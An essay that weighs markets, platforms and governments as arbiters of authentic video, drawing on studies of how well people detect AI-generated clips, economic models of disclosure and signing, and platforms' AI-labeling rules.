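# Who Should Decide What Counts as Authentic Footage: Markets, Platforms or Governments

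## Why viewers can no longer judge footage by eye

For most of the history of film and video, people could treat a recording as fair evidence that something like it had happened in front of a camera. AI systems have weakened that inference. Anyone can now give a video generator a written description or a single photograph and get back several seconds of video showing people, streets or animals that were never filmed. Synthetic media is video, images or audio that AI made in whole or in part. A deepfake is synthetic or manipulated media that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear real. Authentic footage is video that records a real event through a camera and that nobody has altered in a way that changes what it shows, though people dispute where that line falls.

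Video generators are cheap to use. Google announced its model Veo 3 in May 2025, and about a month later, according to Communications of the ACM's *Is It Real, or Is It AI?*, a single director used it to make a television advertisement in three days for $400 in credits. OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, and a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives 26 April 2026 as the date the product closed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that xAI and Google meanwhile carried on with their own video models. Closing a product does not remove the capability, because some generators are open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download and run outside the maker's control.

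### Three questions inside one

People who ask whether a video is real may be asking whether a camera recorded it, whether anyone has altered it since, or whether it shows what people say it shows.

Unaltered footage can still mislead people if its caption is false. Suppose somebody films a flooded street in Jakarta in 2019, and years later a stranger posts the clip with a caption saying that it shows Miami this morning. Examining the pixels would not expose the false caption, because the clip is a real recording that nobody has altered. An older copy of the clip, or someone who recognises the street, could reveal the error.

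Conversely, generated footage can be presented honestly. A museum might show an AI reconstruction of a real shipwreck and label it clearly as one. Some footage is also part recorded and part generated. In outpainting, for example, an AI model extends a genuine video beyond the edges of its frame, so a camera recorded the middle of the picture and software invented the rest.

Authenticity, as defined above, covers a recording and any changes made to it, but not its caption. Most experiments on human viewers are narrower still and test only whether people can tell real clips from AI-generated ones.

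### How well people do

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people aged 18 to 70 to tell real footage from AI-generated footage. None of them worked professionally with AI, computer graphics or video production. Everyone judged the same 36 silent clips, each roughly 8 to 12 seconds long, and could replay a clip as often as they liked before answering. The clips showed film scenes, historical footage and natural environments. Half were real, though the researchers did not tell participants the proportion. Of the other 18, Veo 3 generated six from written descriptions alone (text-to-video), a Lightricks model made six by animating still pictures (image-to-video), and an Alibaba model made six by outpainting.

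Viewers were right 60% of the time overall. They correctly judged 79% of the image-to-video clips and 64% of the real ones, but only 49% of the outpainted ones. They were right about just 43% of the text-to-video clips, mistaking most of the scenes Veo 3 generated from text alone for camera footage.

Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that their viewers leaned towards calling clips AI, but their own averages don't fit that conclusion well. Viewers answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the synthetic ones, or roughly 47% of all answers. The lean does appear in the nature scenes, where viewers called slightly more than half of the real clips synthetic. The ranking of techniques also needs some caution, because each technique came from a different model and each pairing of technique and subject had only two clips. A couple of clumsy clips could account for much of that 79%.

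Whether 60% is a good score depends on what a person with no ability at all would get. On a set that is half real and half synthetic, someone who flips a coin for every clip will be right about half the time. So will someone who answers "real" every time, with a perfect score on the real clips and zero on the synthetic ones. More generally, if viewers say "synthetic" to a share H of the synthetic clips and a share F of the real ones, their accuracy on an even mix is

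(H + (1 − F)) / 2

which equals 50% exactly when H and F are the same. At that point the viewers' answers carry no information about which kind of clip they have just watched. It follows that a score on synthetic clips alone means little until one knows how often the same people accuse real clips. For the Veo 3 clips H was 43% and F was 36%, which works out at about 54%, not far from guessing.

A larger study with different clips found similar overall accuracy. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 US adults in November 2025 and showed each 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly and showed no overall bias toward calling clips real or AI-generated.

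All of those synthetic clips come from 2025 models. Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, tested the company's own newer model, Gen-4.5. It showed 1,043 people 20 five-second clips each, ten of them real and ten that Gen-4.5 had continued from the first frame of a real video, always using the model's first attempt. People were right 57.1% of the time. Runway, which sells video generation and benefits from such a finding, emphasized that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference, because only 99 of them got at least 15 of the 20 right. That threshold is a reasonable test of whether people were guessing. About 2% of people would reach it by luck, or around 22 participants, so luck alone does not explain 99. But the threshold misses most people with a modest ability. If every participant had been right 57% of the time, only about 8% would have reached 15.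 The data therefore fit most people having a slight ability at least as well as they fit a tenth having a strong ability and the rest having none.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) tested seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Every clip shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, the format most useful to a political forger. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips that they could replay up to ten times. They caught 52.6% of the synthetic clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones. Wholly generated scenes were harder to spot than swapped or animated faces. On two other collections, which consist mainly of such faces, the same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes and recognised real clips about as often as they had in *DF26*.

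Volunteers called only 24.0% of the real clips fake and were more than twice as likely to call a clip fake when it was, so they did better than the paper suggests when it describes 52.6% as barely above chance. Its subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is right for one generator. When LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, animated a still from a real video, people called the result fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they did real footage.

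The table puts the two rates side by side, in rounded percentages. The last column applies the formula above.

| Clips | Synthetic clips called synthetic | Real clips called synthetic | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, all techniques | 57 | 36 | 60 |
| Same study, Veo 3 from text | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Xue and colleagues | 62 | 37 | 62 |
| Runway, Gen-4.5 | 56 | 42 | 57 |
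| Shykula and colleagues, all generators | 53 | 24 | 64 |
| Same study, Grok Imagine 1.0 | 77 | 24 | 76 |
| Same study, Kling 3.0 | 59 | 24 | 67 |
| Same study, Veo 3.1 | 48 | 24 | 62 |
| Same study, LTX 2.3 from a still | 25 | 24 | 51 |

Each single-generator row from DF26 is based on 107 to 132 answers, so a difference of a few points between generators is not meaningful, but the gap between Grok Imagine and LTX is far too large to dismiss. Viewers' chances of judging a clip correctly seem to depend heavily on which model made it, which they usually cannot know. Results are broadly similar for scenes of war and disaster. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reviewers were correct on 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones.

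The highest accuracy by human viewers comes from *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Forty people in a university laboratory watched clips of simple physical events, half of them real and half generated by Veo 3.1, and saw each clip twice before judging whether it was real. They were right 78.4% of the time. Their eye movements may help explain this accuracy. In one synthetic clip, a dispenser pours juice but the level of the liquid never changes. People followed the moving stream on the first viewing, and their gaze shifted to the level on the second.

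A second look may not fully explain viewers' success in the study by Shi and colleagues, which had no comparison group that watched only once. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* and DF26 could replay clips too. The subject matter probably also helped. An attentive person can check whether juice pours as it should, but has much less to check in a video of a man talking to his webcam.

Laboratory scores are an uncertain guide to how well people spot synthetic clips in a feed. Several of these tests muted the sound, which may have made the task harder by removing clues such as a voice that does not match the lips. But every participant knew that some clips were synthetic and was asked to identify them, while people scrolling through a feed don't usually check.

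People also judge their own skill poorly. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right after predicting 59%, and the highest-scoring quarter got 82% after predicting 64%. Part of that pattern is due to the short test. With only 18 clips each, luck alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the observed 13.7, so many of the lowest scorers were just unlucky. When participants took a clip for camera footage, those whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were also more inclined to say they would share it with family or friends. This is only a modest correlation, but it suggests that viewers' confidence does little to filter out fake footage.

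### Doubting what is real

Mistaking real clips for synthetic ones gets less attention than being fooled by fakes, but it may do as much damage, partly because it can happen so often. Suppose one clip in ten in a person's feed is synthetic, and the person judges clips as accurately as the participants in Xue and colleagues' study. Out of 1,000 clips, they would correctly call about 62 of the 100 synthetic ones synthetic, but they would wrongly say the same of about 329 of the 900 real ones. More than four in five of the clips they called synthetic would be real. People probably call fewer clips synthetic in daily life than in an experiment that requires a verdict on every clip, but as long as most footage is real, even a fairly low rate of false suspicion casts doubt on many real clips.

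Viewers' inability to tell real footage from fake harms anyone who needs others to believe a recording. Video of a beating or a bombing is of little use to the victims if the public dismisses it as AI-generated. People whom genuine footage exposes have every reason to encourage this doubt, and the advantage they gain from it is known as the liar's dividend.

Watching AI-generated video seems to make people doubt authentic video, even when nobody is deceived. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, one group first watched clearly labeled AI-generated videos while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had started with AI reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgment. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people in every group said the video had been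 digitally altered, including in a group that had watched an unaltered video.

Pooling judgments helps somewhat, though it does not remove the suspicion. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examined a year of activity on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members work out together whether a picture or clip is real. In some posts the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot, which publishes a score after 12 hours showing which way the comments leaned. The crowd was right on 72.3% of 285 such posts, compared with the 58% that would have been right if every post had been called real. Only 44 of the posts were videos, and the crowd got 33 of those right. Submitters presumably pick material they expect to be tricky, so the crowd's accuracy may be different on ordinary posts.

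The crowd called 55 real posts AI and missed 24 AI posts. Over the year, the odds that it would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month. It got better at catching AI posts at a similar pace, though that trend falls just short of statistical significance, and its overall accuracy did not significantly change. The members seem to have become more suspicious of posts in general rather than better at telling which ones were AI.

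Elmas also sorted about 10,700 comments by the kind of argument they made. Seven in ten pointed to something in the picture or sound, such as a warped hand or an odd shadow. Only 3.9% traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, yet such tracing appears in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. Apparently, one member finding the original persuades the forum more than many comments about visual flaws. Most of those summaries belong to posts where the submitter did not know the answer, so the 20.6% measures what persuaded the forum, not what was correct. Still, of the methods here, only finding the original would also expose the false caption on the Jakarta flood.

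### Tools that do not rely on the eye

Tracing a clip by hand is slow, and engineers have built tools that do part of the work. Several use provenance, the record of where a file came from and what people or programs did to it.

A signed record is provenance data that a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches to a file and digitally signs so that later changes can be detected. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. Verification tools use a trust list of the certificate issuers whose signatures they accept.

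A watermark is a signal embedded in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people usually cannot perceive. Google adds one, SynthID, to everything its generative models produce, including Veo's video.

A fingerprint is a compact summary of a file's content, made without changing the file. It is stored in a database so that software can match later copies to it. If nobody has registered a clip, the software will find no match.

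A detector is software that estimates whether a clip is synthetic from its content, without relying on a mark. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the clip, but it makes mistakes. Its false positive rate, the share of real footage it wrongly classifies as synthetic, matters for the same reason as human viewers' mistaken suspicion of real footage.

Marking means putting a machine-readable sign of origin into a file. A label is a visible notice that content is AI-made or altered. These methods don't establish whether a caption is true, although a dated, signed record would show anyone who checked it that the Jakarta clip's caption was false.

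### Who might decide

Somebody has to choose which tools to use, who must use them, and what viewers should see as a result. Some people would leave those choices to buyers and sellers, expecting customers who need authentic footage to pay for proof and firms to compete to supply it. Others would give them to the platforms that show video, which would set and enforce rules for uploads. Supporters of regulation want governments to set by law what AI companies and publishers must mark and disclose. Still others would have no general rule and leave courts, newsrooms and viewers to judge each piece of footage on the evidence around it.

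## The case for leaving authenticity to buyers and sellers

People who would leave authenticity to the market point out that some buyers lose money when they mistake fake footage for real. A news agency that sends out a generated clip of a bombing has to retract it and may lose subscribers. An insurer that accepts a generated video of a wrecked car pays a false claim. These buyers have a reason to pay for proof, which gives firms a reason to compete to supply it cheaply and reliably.

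Most of the published arguments come from policy institutes that oppose particular mandates and say less about what buyers and sellers would do instead. The most developed version is Ball's (2024) *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Ball writes that mandates the technology cannot meet "create the illusion of safety but not the reality of it". He also warns of path dependency, because engineers regularly improve or replace technical standards, and a law that names one standard can keep companies using it after a better one appears.

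His example is AB 3211, a 2024 California bill. It would have required "difficult to remove" watermarks on all AI-generated content, without defining the phrase, and would have made websites with more than two million Californian users label both synthetic and non-synthetic material. The Assembly passed it unanimously and OpenAI supported it, but it never became law. If it had, companies would now be following rules that legislators wrote before Veo 3 existed. New generators come out every few months, faster than most legislatures rewrite statutes.

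Other institutes have taken similar positions. ITIF's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) calls mandatory labelling "neither a reasonable nor effective solution". McIsaac's *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513* (2026), given on behalf of the R Street Institute, opposes a Tennessee bill on deepfakes in political advertising. The institute's stated mission includes promoting free markets. *AI Labeling and Provenance*, a presentation for a study by Virginia's legislature, advises lawmakers not to require a specific provenance standard, though it would require platforms to keep a file's provenance data when people upload or share it.

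A formal model gives some support to the worry that a rule can become outdated as AI generators improve. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) compares a platform that only detects and labels AI content itself with one that also requires creators to declare it. The requirement works better only when AI content is valuable but not dominant. Once AI quality is high, viewers' distrust of the label and the cost of enforcement outweigh the benefits. But the model treats AI as a way of making content cheaper or better, so it has little bearing on forged evidence.

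The lock-in argument is weaker against laws that set a goal and leave the method open. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *The OnlyFans Economy* (Joralemon, 2026), calls for machine-readable marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Private standards can lock people in too. Once cameras, editing programs and websites all read C2PA records, the maker of a better system would have to persuade the companies behind all of them to switch. But a private coalition can at least revise its specification without waiting for a legislature.

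### Why unproven footage loses value

The economic reasoning behind the market case begins with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Akerlof's example was the used car. The owner knows whether the car is good and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer still less.

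In his numerical version, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than p to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. Since buyers won't pay p for a car worth 3p/4 to them, no cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

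The same thing could happen to footage. Suppose a real clip is worth 100 to a buyer, a fake is worth nothing, and 60% of the clips on offer are real. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 60. If filming a real clip costs 70, crews stop filming, only fakes remain, and the price falls to zero. Akerlof counted this loss of honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

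### When proof pays for itself

Sellers of real footage can distinguish themselves from forgers if they have some way to prove what they are selling. One way is what economists call costly signalling, in which a signal is convincing because it would cost a dishonest seller more than the deception would earn. A forger can write "100% real" in a caption as easily as an honest seller can, so the words carry no information. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) warns that a partial confession can also mislead, since someone could gain credibility by admitting to removing a small object from an image while hiding that AI generated the whole of it. A digital signature is supposed to be easy to produce for a person whose camera makes one and hard for a forger, who would have to steal a signing key or trick the camera.

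Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if honest sellers could prove the quality of their goods for free, all but those with the worst goods would have reason to do so. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, works through the result with paintings. Their values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and buyers would pay 50% more than a painting's value to its owner if they knew that value. Suppose any owner can get a free, trustworthy appraisal, but at first only owners of paintings worth $75,000 or more do. Buyers then know that the other paintings are worth less than $75,000, and will pay $56,250 for one of them. Owners of paintings worth more than $56,250 now want appraisals too, which lowers the price of the remaining paintings to about $42,200. This continues until only the owner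 of a worthless painting has nothing to gain from an appraisal, and buyers assume that any painting without one is worthless.

Charging for the appraisal changes the outcome. Autor calculates that if the fee is $5,000, only owners of paintings worth at least $10,000 have them appraised, because on anything cheaper the extra half that the painting is worth to a buyer does not cover the fee. The cheaper paintings go unsold even though their owners are honest. A freelancer with a clip of minor local interest could be in the same position.

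For footage, the share of buyers who look for proof matters at least as much as the fee for signing. In the invented market, suppose the clips are already filmed, signing costs 10, and only some buyers check signatures. The first seller to sign a real clip gets 100 from a buyer who checks and 60 from one who does not. Signing therefore raises the expected price by 40 times the share of buyers who check, so it is profitable only if more than 25% of them do.

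That threshold falls as other sellers join. Buyers who check signatures begin to suspect that clips without one are fake, and offer less for them. In general,

gain from signing = s × (100 − what a checking buyer pays for an unsigned clip)

| Share of other real clips already signed | What a checking buyer pays for an unsigned clip | Gain from signing | Share of checking buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
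| None | 60 | 40s | 25% |
| Half | 43 | 57s | 17.5% |
| All | 0 | 100s | 10% |

If between 10% and 25% of buyers check, the market can settle with either nobody signing or everybody signing, because no seller gains by being the first to change. If an industry coalition or a government pushed the market from no signing to universal signing, sellers of real footage would be worse off. When everyone signs, they net 50 + 40s per clip, where s is the share of buyers who check. If a fifth of buyers check, that is 58, compared with 60 when nobody signs. They would be paying to sign mainly to avoid suspicion. If more than 25% of buyers check, these sellers earn more when everyone signs than when nobody does.

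Wide use of signatures also makes forging them more attractive. A forged signature adds 40s to the price of a fake at the start, and 100s once every real clip has a signature. Signatures stay trustworthy only if the cost of forging one, including any penalty the forger expects, is higher than the amount it adds to the price.

Professional buyers could easily pass the 25% mark. A picture desk or an insurer's claims department can routinely check every clip, so s is close to 100% in its part of the market. But people scrolling through a feed pay nothing for the clip, and few of them investigate. Even on the Reddit forum that Elmas studied, commenters rarely traced an item to its source.

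Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, show that sellers may not volunteer a disclosure if too few customers would understand it. When they don't, mandatory disclosure benefits some customers, possibly all of them, and may benefit firms as well.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions that the Grossman and Milgrom result needs:

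- Quality varies along a single, well-defined scale.
- Sellers know the quality of their own goods, and buyers do not.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The market is either a monopoly or competitive, with no strategic manoeuvring between rival sellers.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Buyers are alike.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller says nothing.
- Everyone knows how quality is distributed across the market.

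Footage fits several of these badly. It has no single scale of authenticity, since an unaltered clip can still carry a false caption. A website that buys a clip from a stranger and resells it may not know whether it is real. Buyers also differ, since a court needs far more proof than someone looking for a funny animal video, who may not want to pay anything for authenticity.

The condition about silence is currently the hardest to meet, because most real footage has no signature. Most people film with whatever device they have and have never thought about signing. A buyer who treated every unsigned clip as fake would be wrong most of the time. Buyers can learn something from a missing signature only after signing becomes common in the market.

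### Who already pays

Some buyers pay to have footage verified. Kellogg Insight's *In a World of Widespread Video Sharing, What's Real and What's Not?* (2022) reports a conversation between the economist Nicola Persico and Bertram Lyons, chief executive of Medex Forensics. Its software works out a video's history from the structure of its file. Lyons said the company worked with police, lawyers, social media companies and investigative journalists. When videos emerged from inside a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian fire, the visual investigations team at The New York Times used Medex to check whether the files looked like camera originals or the output of an editing program. All of these customers stand to lose a case, a reputation or a lot of time if they misjudge a video.

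Companies are also investing in signed records. Ball notes that C2PA's members include Nikon, Sony and the BBC. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists early products or prototypes in areas including cameras, mobile phones, news publishing and digital advertising. This shows that the companies expect demand for the feature, though not that anyone pays more for footage that has it.

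Buyers apparently pay no more for authentic images in stock libraries. Paul Melcher, a consultant with more than 20 years in image licensing, writes in Kaptur's *Why Authentic Visual Content Isn't Paid More and What Would Change That* that "nothing in the current market structure actually rewards authenticity with money". A fully documented news photograph, he says, sits in the same catalogue at the same price as an AI composite that looks vaguely similar. He is writing about still pictures and offers no price data, but he wants photographers to earn more for authentic work, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they get.

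Melcher blames the lack of a signal that buyers can read at a glance. A diamond with a certificate from the GIA, a gem-grading laboratory, sells for more than one without, because the buyer can check the claim on the spot. He suggests grading pictures similarly, from those that the camera signed at the moment of capture down to those that only the distributor vouches for, and charging perhaps 30 to 50% more for authenticated ones. He makes the plausible but unconfirmed prediction that fear of liability will bring in the first customers, because a publisher that uses only verified pictures can defend itself better in court and to its insurer.

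The largest sum cited as spending on authenticity comes from pornography. OnlyFans, where people subscribe to individual performers whose identity the company has verified, took in $7.22 billion in 2024 and paid more than $5.8 billion of that to creators, even though AI-generated pornography was plentiful. Joralemon concludes that subscribers are paying to know that they are dealing with a particular real person, since the content is abundant but its source is scarce.

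The revenue is impressive, but it is weak evidence about footage. Subscribers also pay for conversation and attention, and the figures don't separate that spending from spending on authenticity. OnlyFans verifies who the performer is, but that doesn't show whether someone has altered a given clip. The 2024 figures also predate Veo 3 and Sora 2, so they provide little evidence of how subscribers respond to the best current generators.

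The firms that sell verification do not rely on voluntary demand alone either. Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating pictures and video, writes approvingly of the growing body of provenance legislation. Lyons said regulation was definitely needed, and wanted platforms to examine uploads before re-encoding them. Re-encoding discards information of the kind that his software analyses. Both firms would gain customers from a mandate, so their support for one is poor evidence that the public needs it. Still, even the sellers with the most to gain from a voluntary market are asking for verification to be made compulsory.

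### Private certifiers and their incentives

Buyers and sellers have often set up their own systems of proof. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. Dranove and Jin observe that this testing let makers of good equipment distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. John Moody started rating bonds in 1909, also without any legal requirement to do so.

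Underwriters Laboratories is the best precedent for the market case. Fire insurers wanted its safety tests to be honest because they paid when bad wiring burned down a building. An insurer checking videos of damaged cars has a similar incentive, but no comparable institution pays when a fake misleads the public. A safety mark also stays on a lamp until it reaches the buyer's home, but a video's signed record may be lost as the clip passes through many hands.

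Melcher's other precedent, organic food, relies partly on government. By his own account, its price premium depends on a regulatory framework as well as a label and a certification system.

Certifiers have a reason to be lenient when the companies they assess choose and pay them. Bond issuers choose and pay their rating agencies, and many people blamed the agencies after the financial crisis of 2008. Competition does not reliably solve this problem, and in some of the models that Dranove and Jin review, having several certifiers makes it worse because sellers shop around for the most lenient one. Reputation can even encourage leniency, since a garage that tests exhaust emissions may attract more drivers by becoming known for passing cars that should fail. The firms that issue signing certificates to camera makers and software companies could face the same temptation, and whoever maintains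 the trust list would have to catch the lenient ones.

That gives the keeper of the list a good deal of power. Akerlof wrote in 1970 that private institutions may solve the problem of uncertain quality but tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". Joralemon thinks this is already happening with authenticity. Established companies have known brands, lawyers and the money to build their own systems, all of which an unknown creator lacks. On OnlyFans, creators who want serious protection against stolen copies pay outside services between $150 and $500 a month. Joralemon proposes that the Library of Congress act as a "digital notary", so that nobody has to pay a private gatekeeper to prove where a work came from.

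### Harm to people outside the sale

A buyer and a seller can both be content with a deal that injures somebody else. A person who commissions a fake video of a former partner knowingly buys a fake, and the former partner has no part in the deal. Voters who watch a forged speech likewise had no part in commissioning it. Proof of authenticity protects buyers who want real footage, so it does nothing to stop sales to buyers who want fakes.

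Even honest verification may be in short supply if only the buyer pays for it. Autor notes that information costs nothing extra to share once somebody has it. When one newsroom spends two days confirming that a clip is real and publishes the result, its competitors and their readers benefit for free. Each newsroom then has some reason to wait for another to do the work. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report in *Holding the Line* that this work is getting harder as fakes improve. Economics Online's *As AI makes fake news harder to distinguish from factual information* adds that people on low incomes are least able to pay for verified news, and treats damage to public confidence as an external cost that calls for government action.

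Defenders of the market would rely on liability to deter harmful fakes. Ball would punish people who distribute deepfakes with provable malicious intent, but not the people who make the tools. A forger who expects to pay for the victim's loss has to include it in his own costs, so the price of the fake reflects a harm that the buyer and seller would otherwise ignore.

Ball shows that American law does not yet do this consistently. Some states recognise neither a right of privacy nor a right to control the use of one's own image, and others protect only public figures. Many allow a lawsuit only if the misuse was commercial, which would exclude fakes made for revenge. Ball wants legislatures to close these gaps. He would also have the largest platforms decide on victims' removal requests by a fixed deadline, perhaps ten business days, and protect platforms that comply from lawsuits. His market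 approach therefore relies on a substantial amount of law.

Liability works best when one identifiable person has injured another and has the money to pay. An anonymous forger abroad is hard to sue, and a ruling two years later will not undo a humiliation. Voters have even less recourse. A forged clip released just before an election might harm several million people very slightly, leaving none of them with enough at stake to sue.

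Markets also rely on reputation. Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying. This should discipline a news agency, which hopes to sell footage for decades, but it does little to deter someone who opened an account yesterday and will abandon it tomorrow.

Requiring a deposit gives strangers something to lose. The American Enterprise Institute has published a proposal for an official repository of election material, whose operator could charge a deposit for posting and keep it if the content proved false or misleading, whether or not AI had made it. This is a simple form of costly signalling, since honest campaigners get their money back and liars lose it if caught. But someone must still decide what is misleading in the middle of a campaign, and the proposal concedes that people would need confidence in the electoral commission's neutrality.

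## The case for letting platforms set the rules

Few people scrolling through YouTube, Instagram, TikTok or X will ever inspect a file's signature, so a market in proof of authenticity does little for them. Supporters of platform rules want the platform to do the checking, since it can examine each file on upload and show the result to every viewer.

Platforms also work at a scale that no newsroom or court could match. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company displayed AI labels on more than 130 million reels, or short videos, on Facebook and more than 220 million on Instagram during 29 days of October 2024. Meta can also find and label every identical copy of a video across its services, which nobody outside the company has the access to do. The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its content decisions, considered a clip of President Biden that someone had looped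 to suggest inappropriate behaviour. It recommended that Meta label misleading altered media, including all identical copies, instead of removing it.

Platforms know things about uploaders that the footage doesn't show. In a post quoted in BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that platforms should show where an account is based, how old it is and what else it has posted. If the stranger who posted footage of the Jakarta flood as Miami had opened the account three days earlier and already posted footage of floods in four other cities, viewers would have good reason to doubt the caption.

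Companies can also change their rules quickly. On 3 March 2026, during fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a rule on AI-generated war footage that took effect the same day. Few legislatures could have passed a similar rule in time.

### What the platforms require

The table covers ordinary posts, since advertisements have separate rules. It draws mainly on YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a Meta help page, a TikTok announcement (2025) and X's *Original Content Rewards Program*.

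| Platform | What creators must disclose | What the platform labels automatically | Where the label appears | Penalty for not disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic video that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Output of its own AI tools, files with C2PA data showing AI use, and clips its detector flags | Below the player, or over the picture on Shorts | For persistent offenders, a label they cannot remove, removal of content, or suspension from the programme that pays creators |
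| Meta | Photorealistic video and realistic audio that anyone created or altered digitally, with or without AI | Files with a readable sign of AI use, and some output of its own tools | On the post if AI created the content, in a menu if AI only modified it | Unspecified ("may be penalties") |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated content | Files with Content Credentials showing AI use, and clips its detector flags | With the video | Its rules prohibit unlabelled realistic AI content |
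| X | AI-generated video of armed conflict, if X pays the creator | In testing | On the post | No payments for 90 days, then none permanently |

YouTube used to rely on creators to disclose AI use. According to its *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, most labels appeared in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. In May 2026 the company moved the label for realistic content into plain view and began adding it to some clips whose creators had not disclosed AI use. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* limits these added labels to clips in which YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use".

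Creators can usually remove an automatic label by answering "No" when YouTube asks whether they used AI. They cannot do so if the clip came from YouTube's own tools, if its C2PA data shows that AI generated it, or if a reviewer applied the label. This option protects people whose real footage the detector has misjudged. But it also limits the new system mostly to catching creators who forgot to disclose, because a forger who has stripped the C2PA data can answer "No" and avoid the label unless a reviewer applies one.

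Meta's rule is broader than YouTube's in that it covers alterations made without AI, but its labels can be harder to find. Meta puts a label on the post for a wholly generated video of shoppers in a market, but a real video of a politician in which AI has changed a single gesture may get a label only in the post's menu, even though it could mislead people far more.

X does not generally require users to disclose AI. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans manipulated or out-of-context media that may cause widespread confusion on public issues, threaten public safety or do serious harm, but the company says it may not act when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading. The "Made with AI" label X introduced in March 2026 was optional, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). X may add automatic labels later. Hutchinson's *X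 experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) reports that the company is developing labels that would show viewers how a creator used AI and give the creator more detail to use in contesting the claim.

The war-footage rule remains in force, and X has carried it over into the payment programme it began rolling out in September 2026. But it is narrow. X stops paying the offender but does not stop anyone from sharing the footage, as 404 Media reported. Accounts belonging to political or government organisations cannot join the programme, so the rule does not affect a defence ministry that posts generated footage of a missile strike.

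The threat of suspension could still deter creators whom X pays. Suppose an account earns $20 a day from X, and posting a fake strike without disclosing the AI would bring in an extra $300. A 90-day suspension would cost the account $1,800, so posting without disclosure would lose money on average if X caught more than one such clip in six. Replacing a suspended account also takes time, because X pays a new account only once it has 500 verified followers and 500,000 views from verified users within 90 days.

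### How many viewers a label reaches

A rule only helps if viewers notice a label. For advertisements, *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) says that the maker of an AI tool marks the file, the advertiser declares the use of AI, and the platform looks for marks and displays a label. A simple calculation shows that the losses at each step add up quickly for ordinary clips whose uploaders declare nothing.

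Suppose AI tools mark 80% of the clips they generate, 50% of those marks survive until upload is complete, platforms read 70% of the surviving marks, and 30% of viewers notice the resulting label. These are invented figures. Out of 1,000 AI-generated clips, each with one viewer, 800 start with a mark, 400 keep it, 280 get a label, and 84 viewers notice:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084, or 8.4%

If platforms preserved and read every mark, the label would reach 24% of viewers.

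| What improves | Share of viewers the label reaches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4% |
| AI tools mark every clip | 10.5% |
| Platforms read every surviving mark | 12% |
| Every mark survives upload | 16.8% |
| Every mark survives and platforms read them all | 24% |
| The same, and 60% of viewers notice | 48% |

Better handling by platforms nearly triples the label's reach, which is a strong reason to give them responsibility. They also control how prominent the label is, so they can increase the share of viewers who notice it. But even if every viewer noticed every label, a fifth of the clips would still have none because they were never marked.

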